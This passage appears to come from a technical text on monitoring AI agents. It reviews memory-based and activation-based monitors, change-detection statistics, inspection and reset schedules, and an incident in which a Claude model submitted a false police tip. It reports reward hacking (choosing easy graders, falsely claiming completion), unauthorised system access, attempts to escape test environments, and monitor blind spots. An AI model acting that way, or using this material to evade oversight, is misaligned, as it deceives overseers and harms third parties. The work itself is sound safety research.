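The biggest difference came from a stress test on length. The researchers took 200 long cases and added the paragraphs of each in order of relevance to the safety problem, starting with the most relevant. As the text grew to more than 8,000 words, the safety rate fell from about 79% to 76% for TRACE, and from about 78% to 55% for MAGE. This is good evidence that a memory of 512 tokens, MAGE's limit in this test, can lose an early warning as irrelevant text accumulates. The test does not show what happens when a warning is missing, because the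 most relevant paragraph was always included.

Without the compressed vectors, TRACE's accuracy on R-Judge fell from 93.4% to 47.9%, roughly the level of a coin toss. TRACE keeps the second network's weights fixed, and nearly all of the training takes place in the compressor, so removing the compressor's output removes almost everything the system learned, whether or not it had anything to do with memory. The drop is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for Hong and colleagues' interpretation that the vectors are important for directing attention.

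ShadowMem also judges an action before it happens, while TRACE classifies a completed record. Hong and colleagues leave using TRACE during a run to future work. People can read ShadowMem's notes to find out why it blocked an action, but they can't read TRACE's 16 latent vectors.

### Carrying a risk level or a budget

A monitor can also track how risky the run has been so far. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for research agents that work in four stages (planning, experimenting, writing and reviewing). At each stage, a language model rates the risk on a five-level scale. The overall level is the highest rating so far, so a warning from the planning stage still counts during the experiments. It rises by one more level when certain dangers occur together, such as dual-use biology and hazardous synthesis. A second component checks each tool call against all earlier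 calls.

The researchers compared these components with SafeScientist, an earlier system that checks each stage separately. With Qwen2.5-72B as the agent, SafeScientist had a tool-call safety rate of 78.1%. Adding only the cumulative risk level raised the rate to 79.2%, adding only the check of the call history raised it to 89.7%, and adding both raised it to 92.5%. Most of the improvement for tool calls therefore came from checking the call history. The risk level did more for refusals of dangerous requests, which rose from 87.0% to 89.5% when it was added alone.

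The test for dangerous combinations used 80 runs in which SafeScientist had approved every tool call but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. In one of them, the agent looked up a pathogen's genome, searched for antibiotic-resistance genes and then asked for a protein structure prediction. SciTrace caught 63 of the 80, or 78.8%. The benchmark consists of risky tasks, so this figure is weak evidence about false alarms in ordinary research. It also depends on GPT-4o's judgments, which can be wrong. In an informal check on 60 tasks, GPT-4o's safety scores correlated with human labels at about 0.81 in biology and chemistry, but only about 0.62 in physics and materials science.

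Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, replace the risk level with a budget. Their state is

$$h_t = (x, s_t, C_t),$$

where $x$ is the user's request, $s_t$ is the accumulated record and $C_t$ is the total risk cost so far. A set of rules and a language model together assign a cost to each step. Before an action, the overseer samples several possible outputs from the agent and takes a weighted average of the costs of the worst ones. The action may go ahead only if this figure fits within the remaining budget, $B - C_t$.

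Suppose the budget is 20 points and the overseer draws 20 samples for an action, of which 18 use none of the budget and two use 8 points each. The mean is only 0.8 points, but the average of the worst two is 8. The overseer would allow this action at the start of a run but block it once earlier steps had used 14 points, because only 6 would be left.

On Agent Security Bench, averaged over four models, direct prompt attacks succeeded 76.9% of the time without a defence, 63.9% with the best of the other defences, and 45.2% with this method. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the method cut the attack success rate from 47.5% to 3.9%, while the share of useful tasks completed rose from 56.7% to 63.3%.

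The ablation tests show that memory helps, but caution about extreme outcomes helps more. Removing the memory, a model of how risk carries over from step to step, raised the figure from 45.2% to 57.2%. Replacing the worst-case average with the mean cost raised it to 78.9%, about the same as with no defence.

That focus doesn't extend to hidden variables, because each sample is just another output the agent might produce given the same record. The samples cover uncertainty about what the agent will do, but not about how much water is left in a pot. If the cost function rates "leave the kitchen" as harmless, every sample will have a low cost, however little water there is. Pan and colleagues accurately call $h_t$ an "observable safety state".

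### Reading the agent's activations

An agent's internal activations can contain evidence that its text does not. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) use activations to look for *reward hacking*, in which an agent pursues a high score while failing at the real task. They fine-tuned language models on harmless data, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of both. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the activations of the harmless models from those of the hacking models.

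These agents played a text-based household game with some tempting extra actions, such as choosing an easy grader or falsely claiming to have finished. The monitor summarises the activations and the model's uncertainty about each word while the agent reasons about its current step. It adds a little context, including the step number and the type of the previous action, and predicts whether the next action will be bad. It keeps almost no other information about the run.

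For bad actions in general, the activation score alone had an AUROC of 0.565, barely better than chance. Adding the model's uncertainty and the context raised it to 0.667. For explicit reward hacks, the activation score alone reached 0.769, and the full set of features reached 0.756. Context is therefore useful for predicting ordinary mistakes, but this experiment doesn't show that it improves the prediction of reward hacking.

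Comparing the agents gives a better argument for taking context into account. The Qwen model trained only on reward hacking had the highest average activation score, 0.966, but just 1.9% of its actions were exploits. A version trained on a mixture scored 0.894, and 45% of its actions were exploits. An overseer that ranked agents by activation would rate the less dangerous one as the greater risk. Wilhelm and Kao conclude that the score measures a tendency that leads to harmful actions only in some situations.

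### Spread across the text, or missing from it

Kim and colleagues tested hazards that were missing from the monitor's input. The colour camera could not show the wax's temperature or the inside of the bottle, and the researchers knew the truth from another sensor or from filling the bottle themselves. None of the tests on language-model agents deliberately uses hazards missing from the monitor's input, except possibly the activation experiments. Those experiments don't compare against a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the tendency was hidden.

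The hazards in the other tests are mostly spread across the recorded text. GPT-4o found SciTrace's 80 dangerous combinations by judging the recorded sequences, so it had no basis for counting a run that was dangerous for a reason missing from the record. The labels in *SafetyDrift* had a similar limitation. The planted instructions and malicious requests used to test ShadowMem and the budget method are also part of the record. High scores on these tests show that a monitor can find and combine evidence, which is difficult, but they don't show that it can handle a hazard that leaves no evidence in the record.

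A better memory would not fix one of the errors that Hong and colleagues report for TRACE. A user finds an assembly line too slow and asks the agent to speed it up. The agent reads the current settings, raises the speed from 5 to 8 and confirms the change. The benchmark labels this run unsafe, but TRACE classified it as safe. Hong and colleagues comment that "safety depends on unobserved constraints." The change is harmless if the line can run safely at 10 but could injure someone if the limit is 7, and the record is identical in both cases.

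TRACE could learn to flag every speed increase the agent makes without checking the limit. That might be a sensible rule, but it would stop the safe line as often as the dangerous one, much as the colour-only overseer stopped empty bottles almost as often as full ones. Having the agent look up the limit first would be more useful, because it would put the missing fact into the record.

The rice experiment suggests how to test monitors for this weakness. Researchers could simulate two assembly lines with different speed limits, give the monitor the same record for both, and note which line fails. They could then repeat the test with a second monitor that also receives each line's specifications. The difference between the two monitors' results would show how much of the problem comes from the missing specifications.

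## When to raise an alarm, inspect or stop

Even with an accurate risk estimate, an overseer must decide whether to let the agent continue, inspect it more closely or stop the run. Each choice has drawbacks. Statisticians and engineers developed much of the theory behind such decisions for factories, where someone has to judge when to halt a production line or open up a machine that still seems to run well.

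### How long it takes to notice a change

In an earlier example, an agent's tool calls failed 10% of the time normally and 30% of the time once its configuration was corrupted. If the corruption can happen at any step, the overseer must balance detecting it quickly against raising false alarms. *Quickest change detection* is the study of this trade-off.

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a running score, the *cumulative sum* or CUSUM. Let $f_0(x)$ be the probability of observation $x$ before the change and $f_1(x)$ its probability afterwards. The score starts at zero, and each observation updates it:

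$$W_t = \max\left\{0,\; W_{t-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\right\}.$$

The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $h$. For the tool calls, each failure adds $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, to the score, and each success subtracts about 0.25.

The score can't fall below zero, so a long clean record counts for no more than a short one. The monitor can therefore detect a late change about as easily as an early one, because new evidence doesn't first have to outweigh 50 clean calls, as it did in the earlier problem.

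Albert Shiryaev gave a Bayesian version in 1963. He assumed that the change arrives with a fixed probability $\rho$ at each step. His rule updates the probability that the change has already happened and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold. Shiryaev proved that, under this assumption, no other rule gives a better trade-off between the probability of a false alarm and the average delay. If $\rho$ is one in a thousand, the probability that the change has happened reaches about 52% after six failures in a row at the start of a run. Page's score doesn't require a value for $\rho$, which is an advantage when nobody knows how often agents go wrong.

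Gary Lorden showed in 1971 how fast any such rule can be. Let $\gamma$ be the mean time between false alarms, and let $D$ be the average evidence per step once the change has happened:

$$D = \sum_x f_1(x) \ln\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}.$$

The unit of $D$ is the *nat*, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Lorden measured the delay in the worst case, over all the times at which the change could happen and all the records that could precede it. When $\gamma$ is large, the mean delay in that case can't be much shorter than

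$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D},$$

and Page's rule comes close to this limit.

If corruption raises the failure rate from 10% to 30%, $D = 0.3 \ln 3 + 0.7 \ln(7/9)$, or 0.154 nats per step. If the overseer accepts one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the detection delay is $\ln(10{,}000)/0.154$, or about 60 steps. If corruption raises the failure rate to 60%, $D$ is 0.751 nats per step and the delay is about 12 steps.

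### Harms that mature in twenty steps

Suppose the corrupted configuration causes irreversible damage 20 steps after it appears. If the failure rate rises to 60%, the alarm takes 12 steps on average and has at least an 87% chance of coming within 20. In some runs, though, a chance streak of successes delays the alarm until after the damage.

If the failure rate rises only to 30%, the average alarm comes 40 steps too late. An alarm within 20 steps would require about 11 failures in 20 calls, and only a few corrupted runs in a hundred produce that many. Lowering the threshold enough to cut the delay to 20 steps would, by the same formula, cause a false alarm roughly every 22 steps.

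Detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so a monitor can be made much less prone to false alarms with a moderate increase in delay. This helps an organisation that runs many agents. If it runs 1,000, each with one false alarm per 10,000 steps, it gets a false alarm about every ten steps. To reduce that to one per 10,000 steps across the whole fleet, each monitor must become a thousand times less prone to false alarms, which raises the delay for the weaker signal from 60 steps to about 105. The extra delay is acceptable if the harm takes 500 steps to develop, and makes no difference if the harm takes 20, because a 60-step delay was already too long.

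More evidence per step shortens the delay. A second signal that is independent of the failures and as informative as they are would double $D$ and cut the delay from 60 steps to 30. That is still too slow here, but this is why adding a log can help more than choosing a better threshold.

The designer also has to guess how large the change will be. Suppose the monitor is tuned for a failure rate of 60% and the true rate is 30%. A failure then adds 1.79 to its score and a success subtracts 0.81, so the score falls by 0.03 per step on average and may stay low for a very long time. If the monitor is tuned for 30% and the true rate is 60%, the delay is only about 16 steps, compared with 12 for a monitor tuned for 60%. It is therefore safer to tune the monitor for the smallest change that matters.

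None of this helps with a harm that has no observable sign beforehand. If the observations have the same probabilities before and after the change, $D$ is zero and the formula gives an infinite delay. The overseer must then act on a schedule or inspect directly.

### Continue, inspect or reset

Maintenance engineers face this choice with machines that wear out internally. They can model it as a partially observable Markov decision process in which the actions are to keep the machine running, inspect it or replace parts. Karl Johan Åström, a Swedish control engineer, showed in 1965 that the belief contains everything the engineer needs for the best decision. If $V_k(b)$ is the lowest expected cost over the next $k$ steps from belief $b$, then

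$$V_k(b) = \min_a \Big[ c(b,a) + \sum_z P(z \mid b,a)\, V_{k-1}(b^{a,z}) \Big].$$

Here $c(b,a)$ is the expected immediate cost of action $a$, and $b^{a,z}$ is the belief after taking $a$ and observing $z$. An inspection costs money now but can reduce later costs by producing a more informative observation.

The set of possible beliefs is infinite, so nobody can compute $V_k$ separately for each one. Richard Smallwood and Edward Sondik found another way to compute it in 1973. The expected cost of any fixed plan is a weighted average of its costs in the individual states, so it is a linear function of the belief. The lowest expected cost at each belief is the minimum of these functions, and for a finite number of steps only finitely many plans are needed. Their example was a machine whose internal parts can fail unseen. For such machines, the best rule is often to continue when the probability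 of a fault is low, replace when it is high and inspect in between, where the result is most likely to change the decision.

The pot with three heat levels can be worked out by hand. Suppose a reset carries a penalty of 1 and returns the pot to the lowest level, while a fire carries a penalty of 10, after which somebody puts a new pot on the stove. A fire takes at least three steps to develop, so an overseer that resets the pot every two steps prevents every fire.

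| Reset after | Chance of a fire first | Average cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 steps | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 steps | 1/8 | 0.71 |
| 4 steps | 5/16 | 0.98 |
| 5 steps | 1/2 | 1.21 |
| Never | 1 | 1.67 |

Resetting every two steps has the lowest average loss of these and requires only a clock. A memoryless monitor can't follow that schedule. It estimates the same risk, 1/6, at every step, so a fixed rule based on that estimate either always resets the pot or never does. The expected loss from fires without a reset is 1.67 per step, so the monitor resets every time and loses 1 per step, twice as much as necessary. Resetting at random, with a probability of about two thirds at each step, reduces the average loss only to 0.82, because it sometimes lets a fresh pot continue but also sometimes leaves a hot one.

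The costs also determine the alarm threshold, which was assumed in the earlier examples. Postponing a reset by one step saves 0.5, the average cost of a step under the best schedule. If the pot catches fire during that step, the cost is 10 instead of the 1 for a reset, a difference of 9. Postponing is therefore worthwhile only if the risk of fire in the next step is below $0.5/9$, or about 5.6%. After two quiet steps the risk is 12.5%, so the overseer should reset. With a threshold of 30%, it would wait for five quiet steps, and half the pots would catch fire before the reset. If a fire cost 1,000, the right threshold would be 0.05%.

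Now add the option of looking at the pot. After two quiet steps, there is a 1/4 chance that it is still on the lowest level, in which case the overseer avoids a reset worth 1. There is a 1/2 chance that it is on the middle level, which allows one more safe step, worth 0.5. On the third level, the overseer resets as it would have done anyway. Looking is therefore worth up to

$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac12 \times 0.5 = 0.5,$$

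or half the cost of a reset. If a look costs 0.2, inspecting the pot after two steps and acting on the result lowers the average cost from 0.50 to 0.38 per step. A permanent thermometer would lower it to 0.25, since the overseer would reset only pots that had reached the third level, which takes four steps on average. It would be worth buying if it cost less than 0.25 per step to run.

These calculations depend on knowing how fast the pot heats up. On the high burner setting, where the pot rises at every step, the two-step schedule still prevents every fire because it is based on the shortest possible time to a fire, while the three-step schedule would let every pot catch fire. An overseer that doubts its estimates of the average time to a fire therefore has good reason to plan around the shortest time. For larger problems, the exact calculation soon becomes impractical. Christos Papadimitriou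 and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan for a POMDP over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete.

### Choosing what to look at

An overseer often has several ways to inspect. In *active diagnosis*, it chooses actions that will distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. For example, the ban on consecutive edits exposed a corrupted database. The overseer can also pick, at each point, the test whose result has the highest mutual information with the hidden state.

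In the earlier customer-list example, a log entry at step three raised the probability that the agent had copied the list into its private notes to 33%. Suppose the overseer can either ask the agent what its notes contain or search them directly. If the agent mentions customer data 30% of the time when it copied the list and 10% of the time when it didn't, its answer provides an average of 0.04 bits of information about whether it copied the list. If a search finds a copied list 95% of the time and never reports one that isn't there, it provides an average of 0.80 bits, about 18 times as much.

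Information is useful only if it can change the decision. If the overseer stops any run with a risk above 10%, asking the agent doesn't help, because the risk becomes 60% if the agent mentions customer data and 28% if it doesn't. A search can change the decision, because finding nothing lowers the risk to 2.4% and the agent can continue. An overseer that picked the most informative test might also spend time on a harmless question, such as which of two equivalent libraries the agent installed.

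Before the run, a designer who can afford only a few of the available sensors or logs faces a version of this problem called *sensor selection*. The usual shortcut is to pick the most informative one first, then repeatedly add the one that provides the most additional information. If the readings are independent of each other once the hidden state is known, the chosen set is guaranteed to provide at least 63% of the information that the best set of the same size would.

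The guarantee fails when two logs are useful only together. For example, one log might record whom the user agreed to pay and another whom the agent paid. Neither log alone is enough to detect a payment to the wrong person, but together they would expose every one. A designer who scores them separately may therefore add neither. For this kind of harm, it is better to start with a harmful run and a harmless one that leave the same record, then ask which added entry would make the records differ. This works well for a few pairs of runs, but finding the smallest set of sensors that makes a fault diagnosable in a whole system is NP-hard, so large systems need shortcuts here too.

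### The same options for AI agents

An overseer can inspect an AI agent's work by checking the current state of the system instead of the record of what the agent did. It can compare the files, user accounts, access tokens and permissions with a list of what should be there. This would reveal an unexpected administrator account even if its creation was never logged. How often to inspect depends on how long the harm takes. If an attacker needs 20 steps to exploit such an account and the overseer needs 5 steps to check and respond, the overseer should inspect at least every 15 steps. Inspection uses computing time, interrupts the work and involves some loss of privacy. The inspector also needs broad read access, which makes it a target for attackers. Inspection finds only changes that are still present in the system, so checking permissions won't reveal an email that has already been sent.

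A scheduled reset gives the agent a clean machine, new credentials and an empty context. This limits how far any unseen problem can develop, including one that nobody thought of. After each reset, the agent has to work out where it left off. If that takes 5 steps and the overseer resets the agent every 50, the job takes about 10% longer. Resets add little work when the job splits naturally into short tasks, but a lot when it depends on a long investigation.

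The analogy with machines is weaker for resets. A new bearing is unworn, but a new copy of an agent has the same model and therefore the same dispositions. If a malicious instruction sits in the project's files, the new copy will read it too. A reset also does not undo what the agent has already done to the outside world. Resets work for dangers that accumulate in the part being replaced, such as a context filling up with misleading text, so the designer needs to know where the danger accumulates before relying on a reset.

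*Checkpoints* are saved copies to which the overseer can return. By a common approximation, which John Young published in 1974, the best interval between them is $\sqrt{2CM}$, where $C$ is the time taken to save one and $M$ is the mean time between failures. If saving takes as long as half a step and a run needs rolling back every 400 steps on average, the interval is 20 steps. But the formula is meant for failures that somebody notices at once. With a detection delay of 60 steps, the three latest checkpoints already contain the corrupted configuration, and an overseer that keeps only those can't return to a clean one. The designer should keep checkpoints for longer than the slowest plausible detection would take. A checkpoint can also be a point at which the agent waits for approval, which is more useful before an irreversible action than at fixed intervals. Each such pause takes up a person's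 attention, and people who approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them.

Logging an added variable lets the monitor use information that was previously hidden from it. For the AgentDojo payments, this would mean recording the user's approvals in a form the monitor can check. Logging takes engineering work and storage, and because earlier runs don't contain the new variable, developers have to collect new runs for any monitor that learns from recorded ones. Some variables are also sensitive. For example, a log of every message a user sends creates a privacy risk.

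Change detection is harder to apply to agents than any of these. A factory machine makes the same part all day, so a rise in its defect rate probably means something has gone wrong. An agent may fail more often just because the user has given it a harder task. The score would then correctly detect a change unrelated to danger. Tracking a separate failure rate for each kind of task reduces this problem but leaves less data for each rate. An agent that misunderstands one error message may also fail ten times in a row. Page's score would count those failures as ten independent pieces of evidence, much as the antenna monitor would with a long gust of wind.

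Maintenance engineers can also draw on long histories of similar machines, but developers replace the model behind an agent every few months, and the old failure rates may not apply to the new one. Questioning an agent can also change its behaviour, unlike opening a pump, because the question becomes part of the text the agent acts on. Reading a file from outside the agent avoids this. If an agent might behave well only when it expects a check, the overseer should vary the timing, even though a fixed schedule is cheaper.

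### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In 2026, an AI agent caused harm in a single step, and nobody discovered it for more than two months. Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, it submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police website, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour by its Claude models.

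The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. A monitor that checked the run against this list might have found no clear breach, unless it counted a false tip as destructive.

The falsehood itself was easier to recognise. In the tip, the model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's observation that the website gave no description of the perpetrator. The model left the name and contact fields empty. A monitor that received both the webpage and the completed form would have had good grounds to block the submission, even without evidence from earlier steps. The published details don't settle whether it could have forecast the tip before the model wrote it.

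Anthropic told the police that it discovered the incident on 28 September, 72 days after the submission. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the company found it in its own test logs. If so, Anthropic had kept the evidence, and the long delay was in finding it. The police say Anthropic notified them on 7 October, but a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

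The police also had a record of the tip, but Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they were unaware of it until Anthropic contacted them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. The tip had never reached the investigators, which limited the harm, but officials did not explain why it was marked as spam, so this is weak evidence that the same protection would work again. Nothing in the tip's wording showed that a program had written it. Anthropic knew which runs came from its model, so it was in a much better position to find the error.

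Inspection can include searching old records on a large scale. In September, before Anthropic discovered the tip, its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described a search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff found a fourth incident in that set while assembling material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage that took little compute looked for signs of internet access and passed 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, to Claude for review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

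Two stages make such a search practical, but the second can't recover anything the first discards. If the filter kept 95% of the incidents and the reviewer recognised 90% of those, the search would find 85.5%. The definition of an incident also matters. Anthropic rates the behaviours in its October report, including the false tip, as significantly less severe than the unauthorised access, so a search that reports only cases as serious as the unauthorised access could be accurate without mentioning a false tip.

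Even a thorough search of completed runs can't prevent a submission that takes one step. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that can block an action before it runs. When it detects that a model is aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or has unexpectedly obtained internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That timing is right for irreversible actions. But in the Philadelphia run, the model had been given live webpages to work on, so a rule about unexpected access might not have applied. The overseer would also have needed a rule about what the model could submit on those pages.

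Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has since built tools that, in tests, blocked all the cases in its October report. This shows that the tools can recognise known examples, but not how many new ones they would miss or how much legitimate work they would interrupt. Anthropic has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". This prevents a repeat of the false tip in those evaluations without anyone having to predict which run will produce one, but it also rules out any internal evaluation that needs the live web.
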